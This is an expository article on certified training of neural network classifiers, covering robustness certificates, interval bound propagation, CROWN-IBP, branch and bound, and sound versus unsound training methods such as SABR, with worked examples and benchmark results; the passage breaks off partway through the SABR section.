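# Sound and unsound certified training of neural networks: what a robustness certificate guarantees when the bounds are not exact

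## What a robustness certificate says, and how an inexact bound can prove it

Certified training methods train neural networks so that a program can later prove that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. They were first developed in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify them. Training on such inputs helps, but *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) points to earlier defences that failed against stronger or different attacks. A proof covers every permitted change, including those nobody has tested.

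Sound training methods minimise a true upper bound on the network's worst-case loss, while unsound methods minimise a closer estimate that may fall below the true value. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark for the field, describes the unsound methods as more effective. An unsound loss can yield networks about which one can prove more because the loss only guides training. A verification program computes a separate bound for the finished network, and only that bound has to be true.

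### The classifier, the box and the margin

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed in any coordinate, so the permitted inputs are all x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j. These inputs form a box around x, which researchers call an ℓ∞ ball because the ℓ∞ norm of x′ − x is the largest absolute change in any coordinate.

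On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255. A colour value has 256 levels, so a radius of 2/255 lets every value in the image move up or down by up to two levels, independently of the others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the box around it has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to check one by one.

The margin against a class i is the score of the correct class y minus the score of i. The prediction is correct when all margins are positive. A certificate is a proof that they stay positive everywhere in the box:

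min over x′ in the box, and over i ≠ y, of [ f(x′)ᵧ − f(x′)ᵢ ] > 0

Only the sign matters here. A verifier, meaning a program that tries to produce a certificate or a counterexample, does not need the exact minimum if it can show that the minimum lies above zero. (Some papers subtract in the other order, wrong class minus right class, and then look for a negative upper bound. The condition is the same.)

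The proof holds for one input, one radius and one network. It does not cover another photograph, a rotated copy of the same photograph that lies outside the box, or the same network after further training. It is also deterministic, unlike certificates from randomized smoothing, which De Palma (2026) sets apart in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* because its guarantees are probabilistic.

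### The worst-case loss, and why nobody computes it exactly

Training works with a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores get worse for the correct class. The worst-case loss is its highest value in the box:

L*(x, y) = max over x′ in the box of L(f(x′), y)

When L is cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, it equals log(1 + Σ exp(−marginᵢ)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. This loss falls whenever a margin rises, so substituting a guaranteed lower bound for every margin gives a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. A training procedure can therefore use the same bounds as a verifier.

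Either quantity is hard to compute exactly. Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If every neuron were linear, finding the smallest margin would be a linear programming problem, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time (Bollig, *Verification of Neural Networks*, 2026). But a ReLU has two linear pieces. Fixing each ReLU as active or inactive makes the problem linear again, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this case-splitting as the bottleneck. Its test case is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

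No exact method is always fast unless P = NP. *Reluplex* (2017), the paper behind an early verifier of the same name, proved this by encoding 3-SAT in a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true.

1. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with the literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, build the neuron expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). It equals 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as 1 − x.
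2. Add up the outputs for all k clauses. The sum reaches k exactly when every clause is true.
3. Stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. Bollig's version of the proof uses the expression ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, which is zero at r = 0 and at r = 1 and nowhere else.

A program that could always quickly decide whether such a network reaches the output k, with all the expressions from step 3 at zero, could also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem. Deciding whether a bad input exists is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves coNP-completeness for several robustness questions over ℓ∞ boxes. A bad input is short, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A certificate has to prove that no bad input exists, and no known kind of proof is comparably short in every case.

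Simplifying the problem does not make it much easier. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that it remains hard with two layers and a single output, for any input region that contains an open set, so the difficulty does not depend on the region being a box. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that even for networks with one input and at most four neurons per layer, deciding whether the output stays at or above ½ on the whole interval from 0 to 1 is coNP-complete.

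Approximating the answer with guaranteed accuracy is also hard. For perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a safe radius within a factor of roughly ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons, again unless P = NP. *Fractal Gadgets* has a similar result about the minimum itself for the one-input networks.

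These are all worst-case results about networks built to be difficult, and a given trained network may be much easier to verify. But they do show that although a fast method can always err on the safe side, no fast method can also guarantee a small error for every network.

### Sound, unsound, complete, incomplete

A bound is sound if it is provably never above the true smallest margin or, when it bounds the loss, never below the true worst-case loss. Let m* be the true smallest margin and b a sound lower bound, so that b ≤ m*. If b is positive, m* must be positive too, and this proof is the certificate. The proof holds however far b is below m*, so a very loose positive bound proves the same thing as the exact minimum would.

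If b is zero or negative, the bound does not show whether the network is robust on the box. The true minimum may be well above zero, or the network may be wrong on half the box. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, describe this in the terms used for medical tests. A sound bound allows no false positives, since it never certifies a non-robust input, but it does allow false negatives, which are robust inputs it fails to certify. They say the verifier identifies these inputs as non-robust, which is an overstatement because the verifier has established nothing about them. De Palma and colleagues more accurately call them "undecided".

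An unsound estimate of m* can lie above or below it. For example, suppose somebody evaluates the margin at a thousand random points of the box, takes the smallest value and subtracts 0.1 to be careful. The result may well be closer to m* than many sound bounds are, but it can still exceed m*, so a positive result does not prove that m* is positive.

Completeness is a property of verifiers, separate from soundness. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every case with either a certificate or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may stop without an answer. An incomplete verifier can still be sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is true, and the widely used ones are. The choice between complete and incomplete verifiers depends mostly on how much computation each needs. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*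 (2026), a complete verifier needs a search that is exponential in the worst case, while an incomplete one replaces the search with a polynomial-time relaxation, a simpler problem whose solutions include everything the real network can do.

### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Network A is small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, two classes and therefore a single margin,

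m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The original input is x = 0 and the radius is 1, so the box is the interval [−1, 1]. Since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is just |x|, the margin is 1.5 in the middle and falls in a straight line to 0.5 at either end. The true minimum is 0.5 and the network is robust. (The pair of opposed ReLUs is the same device that holds the inputs at 0 or 1 in Bollig's proof. It creates two equally bad ends, and a network with many inputs of this kind has exponentially many combinations of ends.)

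Interval bound propagation, or IBP, computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the lower limit takes the lower limit of each incoming value that has a positive weight and the upper limit of each one that has a negative weight; the upper limit does the reverse. ReLU never decreases, so one applies it to both limits directly. On Network A the steps are these:

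1. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
2. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x).
3. The margin lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5 − 0 − 0 = 1.5.

The lower limit is −0.5. This bound is sound because it is below 0.5, but it is not above zero, so IBP leaves the case undecided.

The lost unit comes from step 3. ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1 and ReLU(−x) reaches 1 only at x = −1, so no input makes both equal 1. The subtraction still allows for that combination because the intervals don't track that both neurons depend on the same x. IBP can be exact when no such dependence exists. Mao and colleagues give the example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where each input appears once and lies in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], so its ReLU and y both lie in [0, 2], and y reaches both endpoints.

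At smaller radii, a loose bound can still prove robustness. For a box of radius ε around zero, IBP gives Network A a lower bound of 1.5 − 2ε, while the true minimum is 1.5 − ε. At ε = 0.7 the two values are 0.1 and 0.8. The IBP bound is far from the true minimum, but it is positive, so the certificate is as valid as one from an exact bound. IBP certifies every radius below 0.75, whereas the network is robust at every radius below 1.5. At a radius of 1, the network is therefore robust, but IBP cannot certify it.

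A different incomplete verifier would have proved robustness here. Over the interval [−1, 1], the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. Hence ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When these bounds are added, x cancels, so the sum is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5. Linear relaxations of this kind preserve the fact that both terms depend on the same input. They need more computation than IBP, which De Palma lists as the least computationally demanding incomplete verifier, and their bounds are also inexact on larger networks.

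### What an attack can and cannot show

An adversarial attack bounds the minimum from above by searching for a bad input. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the box. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each coordinate, moves every coordinate a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back into the box.

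On Network A, an attack that starts at x = 0.3 with a step of 0.25 moves right, because the margin falls as x grows when x is positive. It reaches 0.55, then 0.80, then 1.05, which it clips to 1. The margin there is 0.5, and further steps change nothing. From a negative start, the attack would end at x = −1 with the same margin. If it started at the original input x = 0, it would stay there, because software commonly gives ReLU a slope of zero at zero, which makes the computed gradient zero. The margin at that point is 1.5, the highest in the box. This is one reason the attack starts at a random point.

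So the attack has found an input with margin 0.5, and the true minimum is at most 0.5. It happens to equal 0.5, but the attack gives no way of telling. Subtract from m(x) a narrow spike built from three more ReLUs,

200 · [ReLU(x − 0.60) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.61) + ReLU(x − 0.62)]

which is zero except between 0.60 and 0.62 and has height 2 at 0.61. The margin there is now −1.11 and the prediction is wrong. The attack visits 0.3, 0.55, 0.80 and 1, sees the same values and slopes as before, and again reports 0.5. More restarts and smaller steps would make the miss less likely, but no finite number of tried points rules out a spike between them.

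An attack that does find a negative margin settles the case at once, since one bad input refutes robustness.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two tools. It first computes a sound lower bound for the box. If the bound is positive, the box is certified. Otherwise, it runs an attack, and any error the attack finds refutes robustness. If the attack finds none, the method splits the problem into smaller parts and repeats both steps on each. The original box is certified only if every part has a positive bound, and a counterexample in any part refutes robustness.

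We can split Network A's input box at x = 0. On the left half, x lies in [−1, 0], so ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1]. IBP therefore gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5. The right half is the mirror image and gives the same bound. Both bounds are positive and the two halves cover the box, so the network is robust at this input. The bound also equals the value found by the attack, so 0.5 is the exact minimum, although the certificate did not need to establish this.

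The choice of cut affects how many parts the program must check. If it had split at x = 0.5, the right part would have given a bound of 0.5, but the left part, [−1, 0.5], would have given 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0. A bound of zero does not rule out a tie between the two classes, so the program would have had to cut the left part again, say at −0.25. The new parts would have given 0.5 and 0.75, completing the proof with three parts instead of two. On a network with thousands of neurons, poor cuts can make the program run out of time before it completes a proof.

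Splitting the input range works with one input but works poorly with 3,072. For large inputs, as De Palma and colleagues explain, verifiers usually split on a ReLU instead, with one branch assuming it is active and the other assuming it is inactive. In Network A the two kinds of split are the same, because ReLU(x) changes state at x = 0. Splitting on ReLUs makes the method complete because there are finitely many branches, and once a branch has fixed every ReLU, the remaining problem is linear and a linear programming solver decides it exactly. *Reluplex* proves the completeness of its own procedure in this way.

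In practice, the aim is to close most branches long before that point. *Reluplex* does this by first solving the linear part without the ReLU constraints, then returning to individual ReLUs only where the solution violates their constraints. This was enough to check various properties of the ACAS Xu networks. If a complete verifier runs out of time, however, the case remains undecided, as it can with an incomplete verifier.

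The table puts the values for Network A side by side with the corresponding cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

| Computation on [−1, 1] | Margin | What it establishes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the original input x = 0 | 1.5 | minimum is at most 1.5 | 0.201 |
| PGD attack, ending at x = 1 | 0.5 | minimum is at most 0.5 | 0.474 |
| IBP on the whole box | −0.5 | minimum is at least −0.5; undecided | 0.974 |
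| Linear relaxation | 0.5 | minimum is at least 0.5; certificate | 0.474 |
| Branch and bound, split at x = 0 | 0.5 | minimum is at least 0.5; certificate | 0.474 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.474, but the IBP bound is about twice as large, so about half of the bound is loss that no input in the box can produce.

### From single inputs to accuracies

Papers report results as shares of a test set. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a sound verifier produced a certificate. Adversarial accuracy is the share on which a given attack found no error. True robust accuracy is the share on which the network is correct throughout the box. It is the quantity of interest, but for the reasons above it usually can't be computed.

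Soundness fixes the order of these numbers. Every certified input is truly robust, because a sound verifier certifies nothing else. Every truly robust input survives every attack, because it has no error for an attack to find. Therefore

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

and adversarial accuracy is in turn no higher than natural accuracy, as long as inputs that the network gets wrong without any change count as errors. The chain holds for one network, one test set and one radius. It also assumes exact arithmetic, and computers add rounding errors of their own.

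The gap between the outer numbers depends on the verifier and the attack as well as on the network. Maleki and Adibi report that, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a slow verifier alone certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes. Running a fast verifier first and the slow one only on the remaining inputs certified 36% in 72 minutes, partly because the slow one often failed to converge. Combining them is legitimate because an input needs a proof from only one sound verifier. This raised the proven lower limit on the network's robust accuracy, but the true value was the same throughout, somewhere between 36% and the upper limit of 48% that they give.

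Mao and colleagues report all three measurable figures for networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. A network trained with IBP bounds has a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an adversarial accuracy of 56.10%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.11 points, but its natural accuracy is only 67.49%. A network trained with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes the loss under attack with the IBP loss, reaches 64.41% certified, 67.69% adversarial and 78.82% natural accuracy. Its true robust accuracy is known only to within 3.28 points.

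A third network, which they trained only on PGD attacks, has the highest natural accuracy of the three (88.67%) and the highest adversarial accuracy (72.41%). They report its certified accuracy as approximately zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It could be the most robust of the three or the least, and we can't tell which from these figures.

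## Training with a sound upper bound

A verifier could certify almost nothing about the PGD-trained network in the last comparison, because PGD training uses only single points in the box. Sound certified training instead puts a verifier's bounds into the loss, so gradient descent moves the weights towards networks that the verifier can prove robust.

### From margin bounds to a loss

For each wrong class i, let bᵢ be a sound lower bound on the margin over the whole box. The training loss is the cross-entropy of these bounds instead of the real margins:

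log(1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ))

The guarantee that this value is never below the worst-case loss depends on two properties of cross-entropy, which De Palma and colleagues give as the usual assumption in this literature. The loss is translation-invariant, meaning that adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged, so it depends only on the margins. It is also monotonic, meaning that raising a margin never raises the loss. The squared distance between the scores and a fixed target has neither property, because it changes when all the scores shift together and can grow when a margin becomes larger than the target requires.

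The loss bound can be loose even when every bᵢ is exact, because the margins against different wrong classes can reach their minimums at different inputs. Suppose the margins against two wrong classes are 1 + x and 1 − x on the interval [−1, 1]. Each has a minimum of 0, so the loss bound is log 3, or about 1.10. But no x makes both margins zero, and the true worst-case loss is about 0.76.

A loss bound below log 2 (about 0.69) certifies robustness, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1 and every bᵢ must be positive.

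### One training step

The bounds usually come from IBP. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out a training step that goes as follows:

1. Describe the box by its centre x and its radius ε.
2. At a linear layer with weight matrix W, compute the layer's ordinary output at the centre, which gives the new centre. Multiply the radii by |W|, the matrix of absolute weights, to get the new radii.
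3. At a ReLU layer, convert to lower and upper limits, apply ReLU to both and convert back.
4. At the last layer, subtract the weights of each wrong class from those of the correct class and bound the difference directly. If the two scores are h and h − 1, with h between 0 and 2, separate bounds allow a margin of −1, although the margin is always 1.
5. Put the bounds into cross-entropy and mix the result with the ordinary loss on the unmodified input, in proportions 1 − κ and κ.
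6. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to the weights and update them.

When κ is above zero, the total can fall below the worst-case loss, so any certificate has to come from the bounds bᵢ, which remain sound.

The bounds require about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for PGD training. An earlier method based on linear relaxations took two minutes per epoch.

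Network A's margin can be written as c − a₁ReLU(x) − a₂ReLU(−x), with c = 1.5 and a₁ = a₂ = 1. In this example, training changes only a₁ and a₂, and κ = 0. On [−1, 1] the IBP bound is c − a₁ − a₂ = −0.5, which gives a loss bound of 0.974. The derivative of the loss bound with respect to each weight is 0.62, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers both weights to 0.69. This raises the IBP bound to 0.12, which is positive, so the input is now certified.

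During training, soundness guarantees only that the network with its current weights is robust at a training input whenever the bound for that input is above zero. The next update can undo this proof. Suppose the next example is x = 3, with the same radius, and belongs to the other class. The step on this example raises a₁ to 1.22, and the bound for the first input drops to −0.41. The network is still robust there, with a smallest margin of 0.28, but IBP no longer proves it. The proof also doesn't carry over to test images, so a verifier has to check the finished network from scratch.

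### Keeping the intervals under control

Early in training, the intervals are usually far too wide. The radius of a neuron's interval scales with the sum of its n absolute input weights. Common initialisations shrink each weight only in proportion to 1/√n, so the radius grows by a factor of order √n at each layer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that training purely on IBP bounds frequently diverges.

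Gowal and colleagues therefore start at ε = 0, where the loss bound equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raise ε to its target, a schedule they found necessary. They also start with κ = 1 and lower it to ½, so that the network first learns to classify. The training radius may exceed the test radius. For MNIST with a test radius of 0.1, they trained at 0.2.

Shi and colleagues (2021) dealt with the growth of the intervals more directly. According to Mao and colleagues in *CTBENCH*, Shi's group rescaled the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, and added a penalty to the loss (a regulariser) that controls which neurons are active. De Palma and colleagues say this removed the gradual change from the ordinary to the robust loss and made training much shorter. The gradual rise in ε remains standard.

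Shi and colleagues also found that batch normalisation before every ReLU helps. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each neuron's values using their mean and spread over the current batch of examples. It is best to compute these statistics on the unmodified inputs and reuse them for the bounds. Once the statistics are fixed, IBP can treat batch normalisation like any other linear layer.

*CTBENCH* found published code in which the batch statistics changed between the ordinary loss and the robust loss, so the two terms described slightly different networks. It fixed this by using one set of statistics per batch. After training, a network normally uses averaged statistics instead, so even a certificate computed at the last training step applies to a slightly different function from the deployed network.

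### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP to get tighter bounds at a tolerable cost. It takes the lower limit l and the upper limit u of every neuron from an ordinary IBP pass. If both have the same sign, the ReLU is already linear on the box. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and the method encloses its ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here α is 1 if u > |l| and 0 otherwise, which gives the smaller area between the lines. A second pass then runs backwards from the margin. At each ReLU, it substitutes the lower line where the neuron has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. It then multiplies by the weights of the layer below, and repeats these steps until it has a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the inputs. The minimum of this linear function over the box is its value at the centre minus ε times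 the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

IBP takes absolute values at every layer, whereas the backward pass takes them once, at the input, after terms of opposite sign have cancelled. Because of this cancellation, the linear relaxation of Network A reached 0.5, while IBP reached only −0.5.

The full CROWN method also uses backward passes to find l and u for every neuron, and its computation grows with the square of the network's depth. CROWN-IBP needs a backward pass only for the margins, which takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class. A later refinement bounds the loss directly, which removes the dependence on the number of classes.

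The training loss uses a mixture of the two margin bounds, (1 − β) times the IBP bound plus β times the CROWN-IBP bound. Any such mixture is also a sound lower bound. Zhang and colleagues usually lower β from 1 to 0 during training, so the linear bounds help while IBP is loosest and training ends on IBP alone. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 they kept β at 1, and their certified accuracy was about ten points above the earlier IBP result. *CTBENCH*, with more careful tuning of both methods, finds CROWN-IBP about one point ahead of IBP at 2/255 and behind it at 8/255.

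### Over-regularisation

An upper bound on the loss can be high because the network is vulnerable or because the bound is loose, and gradient descent lowers it in either case. Training can therefore correct errors that the bound allows but the network can't actually make. The resulting drop in accuracy is called over-regularisation.

For example, Network A could be trained on three inputs with radius 1, x = 0 in one class and x = 3 and x = −3 in the other. With its original weights, the network is robust at all three, with a smallest margin of 0.5 at each. But IBP cannot certify all three for any values of c, a₁ and a₂. The outer inputs require 2a₁ > c and 2a₂ > c, so a₁ + a₂ > c, while the middle input requires a₁ + a₂ < c. Training on IBP bounds will push the network away from its original weights, even though they were already robust.

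A network with adjustable thresholds has a way out. IBP can certify all three inputs for the margin

1.5 − 3 ReLU(x − 1) − 3 ReLU(−x − 1)

because neither ReLU changes state inside any of the boxes. Larger networks can adapt as well. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments on MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.79% of the test images, and an exact solver with ten minutes per image certified only 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the gap was wider, 44.12% against 50.02%.

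The adaptation lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In *CTBENCH*, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 91.27% with ordinary training and 48.51% with IBP training at 8/255. Some of this loss may come from robustness itself rather than over-regularisation. Shi and colleagues suspected that IBP training lowers accuracy by switching off neurons. But Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP switches off more neurons than IBP on MNIST at radius 0.1 and still has higher natural and certified accuracy, so inactive neurons can't be the whole explanation.

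### The paradox of tighter relaxations

Tighter bounds usually don't train better networks, although they should if loose bounds cause over-regularisation. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.3 with each of five relaxations. They measured tightness beforehand on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the table, hBox keeps exact linear expressions except at unstable ReLUs, where it uses intervals. DeepZ resembles CROWN but makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN-IBP has β fixed at 1.

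| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss continuous in the weights | Sensitivity | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% |

They certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, which leaves open whether the networks trained with the tighter relaxations were worse or only harder for those relaxations to certify. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) removed this ambiguity by certifying every network with the same complete verifier. IBP still came first, with 77.23% certified accuracy on a smaller MNIST network at radius 0.3, against 66.69% for CROWN bounds (called DeepPoly in the paper).

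The fault must lie at least partly in the optimisation. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so on any network it certifies every input that IBP certifies. The weights with the highest certified accuracy under IBP therefore do at least as well under hBox, and hBox's own best weights can't be worse. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem for any strictly tighter relaxation, but gradient descent fails to find hBox's best weights.

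Their explanation has two parts, discontinuity and sensitivity. To see the discontinuity, consider a margin of ReLU(x + w) + 1 on [−1, 1], where w is a trainable number between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN also gives 1 when w is at most zero, but once w is positive, α switches from 0 to 1 and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1. A small decrease in w would restore it to 1, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump and points towards larger w, which raises the bound only gradually.

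The example also shows that CROWN is not always tighter than IBP. On an IBP-trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, Zhang and colleagues certified 89.32% of the images with IBP and 34.74% with CROWN. In this debate, "tighter" usually describes bounds on networks that were not trained with IBP.

Sensitivity is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. IBP bounds change piecewise linearly as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. In DeepZ and CROWN, the ratio u/(u − l) puts the weights into denominators, and further layers multiply the complexity. For a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons, the formula in the paper allows ratios of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. This is a theoretical upper limit, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

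Lee and colleagues (2021) had earlier blamed non-smoothness, meaning large changes in the loss along the path of training. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory behind this assumes continuity, which hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP all violate. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations over-regularise at large radii. In a small network trained with one of these methods, they saw the weights stop growing and then shrink as ε passed 0.2. Over-regularisation may be part of the explanation for some relaxations, but it can't explain why hBox does worse than IBP.

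The best evidence that jumps do harm is an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. The others widened it by at most that amount, which made them tighter, but the amount jumped as the interval's limits changed, which made them discontinuous. At one setting, the continuous version reached 77.3% certified accuracy. A version with few jumps reached 79.6%, one with many jumps reached 71.9%, and the one with the most reached only 11.3%, about what a network gets by always predicting the same digit. So a few jumps can be worth accepting for a tighter bound, but many ruin training. They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but removing one defect tended to introduce another, and none of the modified versions outperformed IBP.

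### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues left the relaxations alone and smoothed the loss instead. They replace the loss at the current weights by its average over weights with added Gaussian noise:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σ

They prove that the averaged loss has no jumps, is differentiable everywhere and has shallower local minima. The choice of σ is delicate. On a small network, 10⁻⁶ left the bad minimum in place, 5 · 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 · 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat. (The average also bounds the worst-case loss only on average over the noisy networks, not for the network at θ itself.)

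This average can't be computed exactly, so its gradient is estimated in two ways. One method, PGPE, evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite noisy weights and uses only the differences, so it also works with bounds that have no usable gradient. With PGPE, CROWN bounds beat IBP at every radius tested, which reversed the ranking of the relaxations, partly because IBP did worse than under ordinary gradient descent. Compared with ordinary IBP training, CROWN with PGPE did better at small radii (for example, 38.95% against 37.69% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255) but worse at 8/255 (22.19% against 25.72%). Some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs.

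The other method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at a few noisy points and is up to 40 times faster. On a five-layer network at 2/255, it raised CROWN training from 53.16% to 54.91%, compared with 45.36% for IBP and 53.81% for MTL-IBP. Averaged gradients still contain no information about jumps, so this improvement suggests that sensitivity was at least as much of an obstacle as discontinuity. At 8/255, RGS reached 25.25%, well below IBP's 29.12%, but starting from an IBP-trained network raised it to 29.25%, about the same as IBP. The CROWN bounds themselves take too much computation for RGS to be used on the larger seven-layer networks that have the best published results.

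### Propagation tightness

The poor results at large radii suggest that IBP's strong regularisation is sometimes useful. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced propagation tightness to measure it. This is the radius of the smallest box that contains all of a network's outputs, divided by the radius of the box that IBP computes. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when the IBP box is far too large.

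For a network of two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε and the IBP radius is |W₂||W₁|ε. Tightness is the first divided by the second. For example, if the hidden neurons are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and the output is their sum, the output equals 2x₁. Its exact radius is 2ε, but IBP gives 4ε, so the tightness is ½. With random initial weights and 500 hidden neurons, the expected tightness is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Shi and colleagues' rescaling doesn't change the tightness, because it scales both radii equally.

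A tightness of 1 severely restricts the weights. All paths from a given input to a given output must contribute with the same sign, because IBP cannot account for cancellation between paths. In a two-layer linear network with ten inputs and ten outputs, this leaves at most 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix free. For linear networks, and under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the extra gradient from the IBP loss pushes training towards greater tightness. For a ReLU network, one can compute a local tightness by fixing which neurons are active at a given input and comparing how fast the two boxes grow from there. On a small MNIST network, this local value was within 0.5% of the exact one up to the training radius.

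*CTBENCH* compares propagation tightness with certified accuracy across training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the small radii, lower tightness always goes with higher certified accuracy, and the best networks have tightness close to zero. IBP bounds are nearly useless on such networks, but the benchmark certifies them with branch and bound, which doesn't need tight IBP bounds. At the large radii, tightness is much higher throughout and the pattern no longer holds. The best network is not always the least tight, and networks of similar tightness differ considerably in certified accuracy. These are correlations among a handful of methods, so they don't show that lowering tightness would by itself improve a network. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large boxes leave many more neurons unstable, which makes verification exponentially harder, and that strong regularisation is then needed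 just to keep verification feasible.

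## Training with an unsound estimate of the worst-case loss

IBP is easier to train on than tighter relaxations, but its loose bounds lower accuracy. Unsound methods usually use IBP for part of the calculation and an adversarial attack for the rest. The worst-case loss is at least the loss at the attacked point, x_adv, and at most the IBP loss. A value between these two may be closer to the worst-case loss than either, but it may also be below it, so it can't be used to prove anything about the network.

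On Network A, the attack happens to find the exact worst-case loss, 0.474. Network B is a lopsided variant on which the attack can miss:

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(−x)

On [−1, 1], this margin falls to 0.5 at x = 1 and to −0.5 at x = −1, so the network is not robust, and its worst-case loss is 0.974. An attack that starts at x = 0.3 moves right, stops at x = 1 and gives a loss of 0.474. With random starting points, this happens about half the time. IBP gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin and an upper bound of 1.701 on the loss.

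### SABR: a small box around an attacked point

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proposed SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions. It runs IBP on a small part of the box, close to the worst point that an attack has found. For a training input x, the steps are as follows:

1. Set the radius of the small box to λε, where the tuning parameter λ lies between 0 and 1.
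2. Run a PGD attack in the full box and keep the point x_adv with the highest loss.
3. Move x_adv to the nearest point c whose coordinates all lie within ε − λε of those of x. The small box around c then fits inside the full box and still contains x_adv.
4. Run IBP on the small box and put the margin bounds into cross-entropy.

If bᵢ(c, r) is the IBP lower bound on the margin against class i in the box with centre c and radius r, the loss is

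L_SABR = log(1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ(c, λε)))

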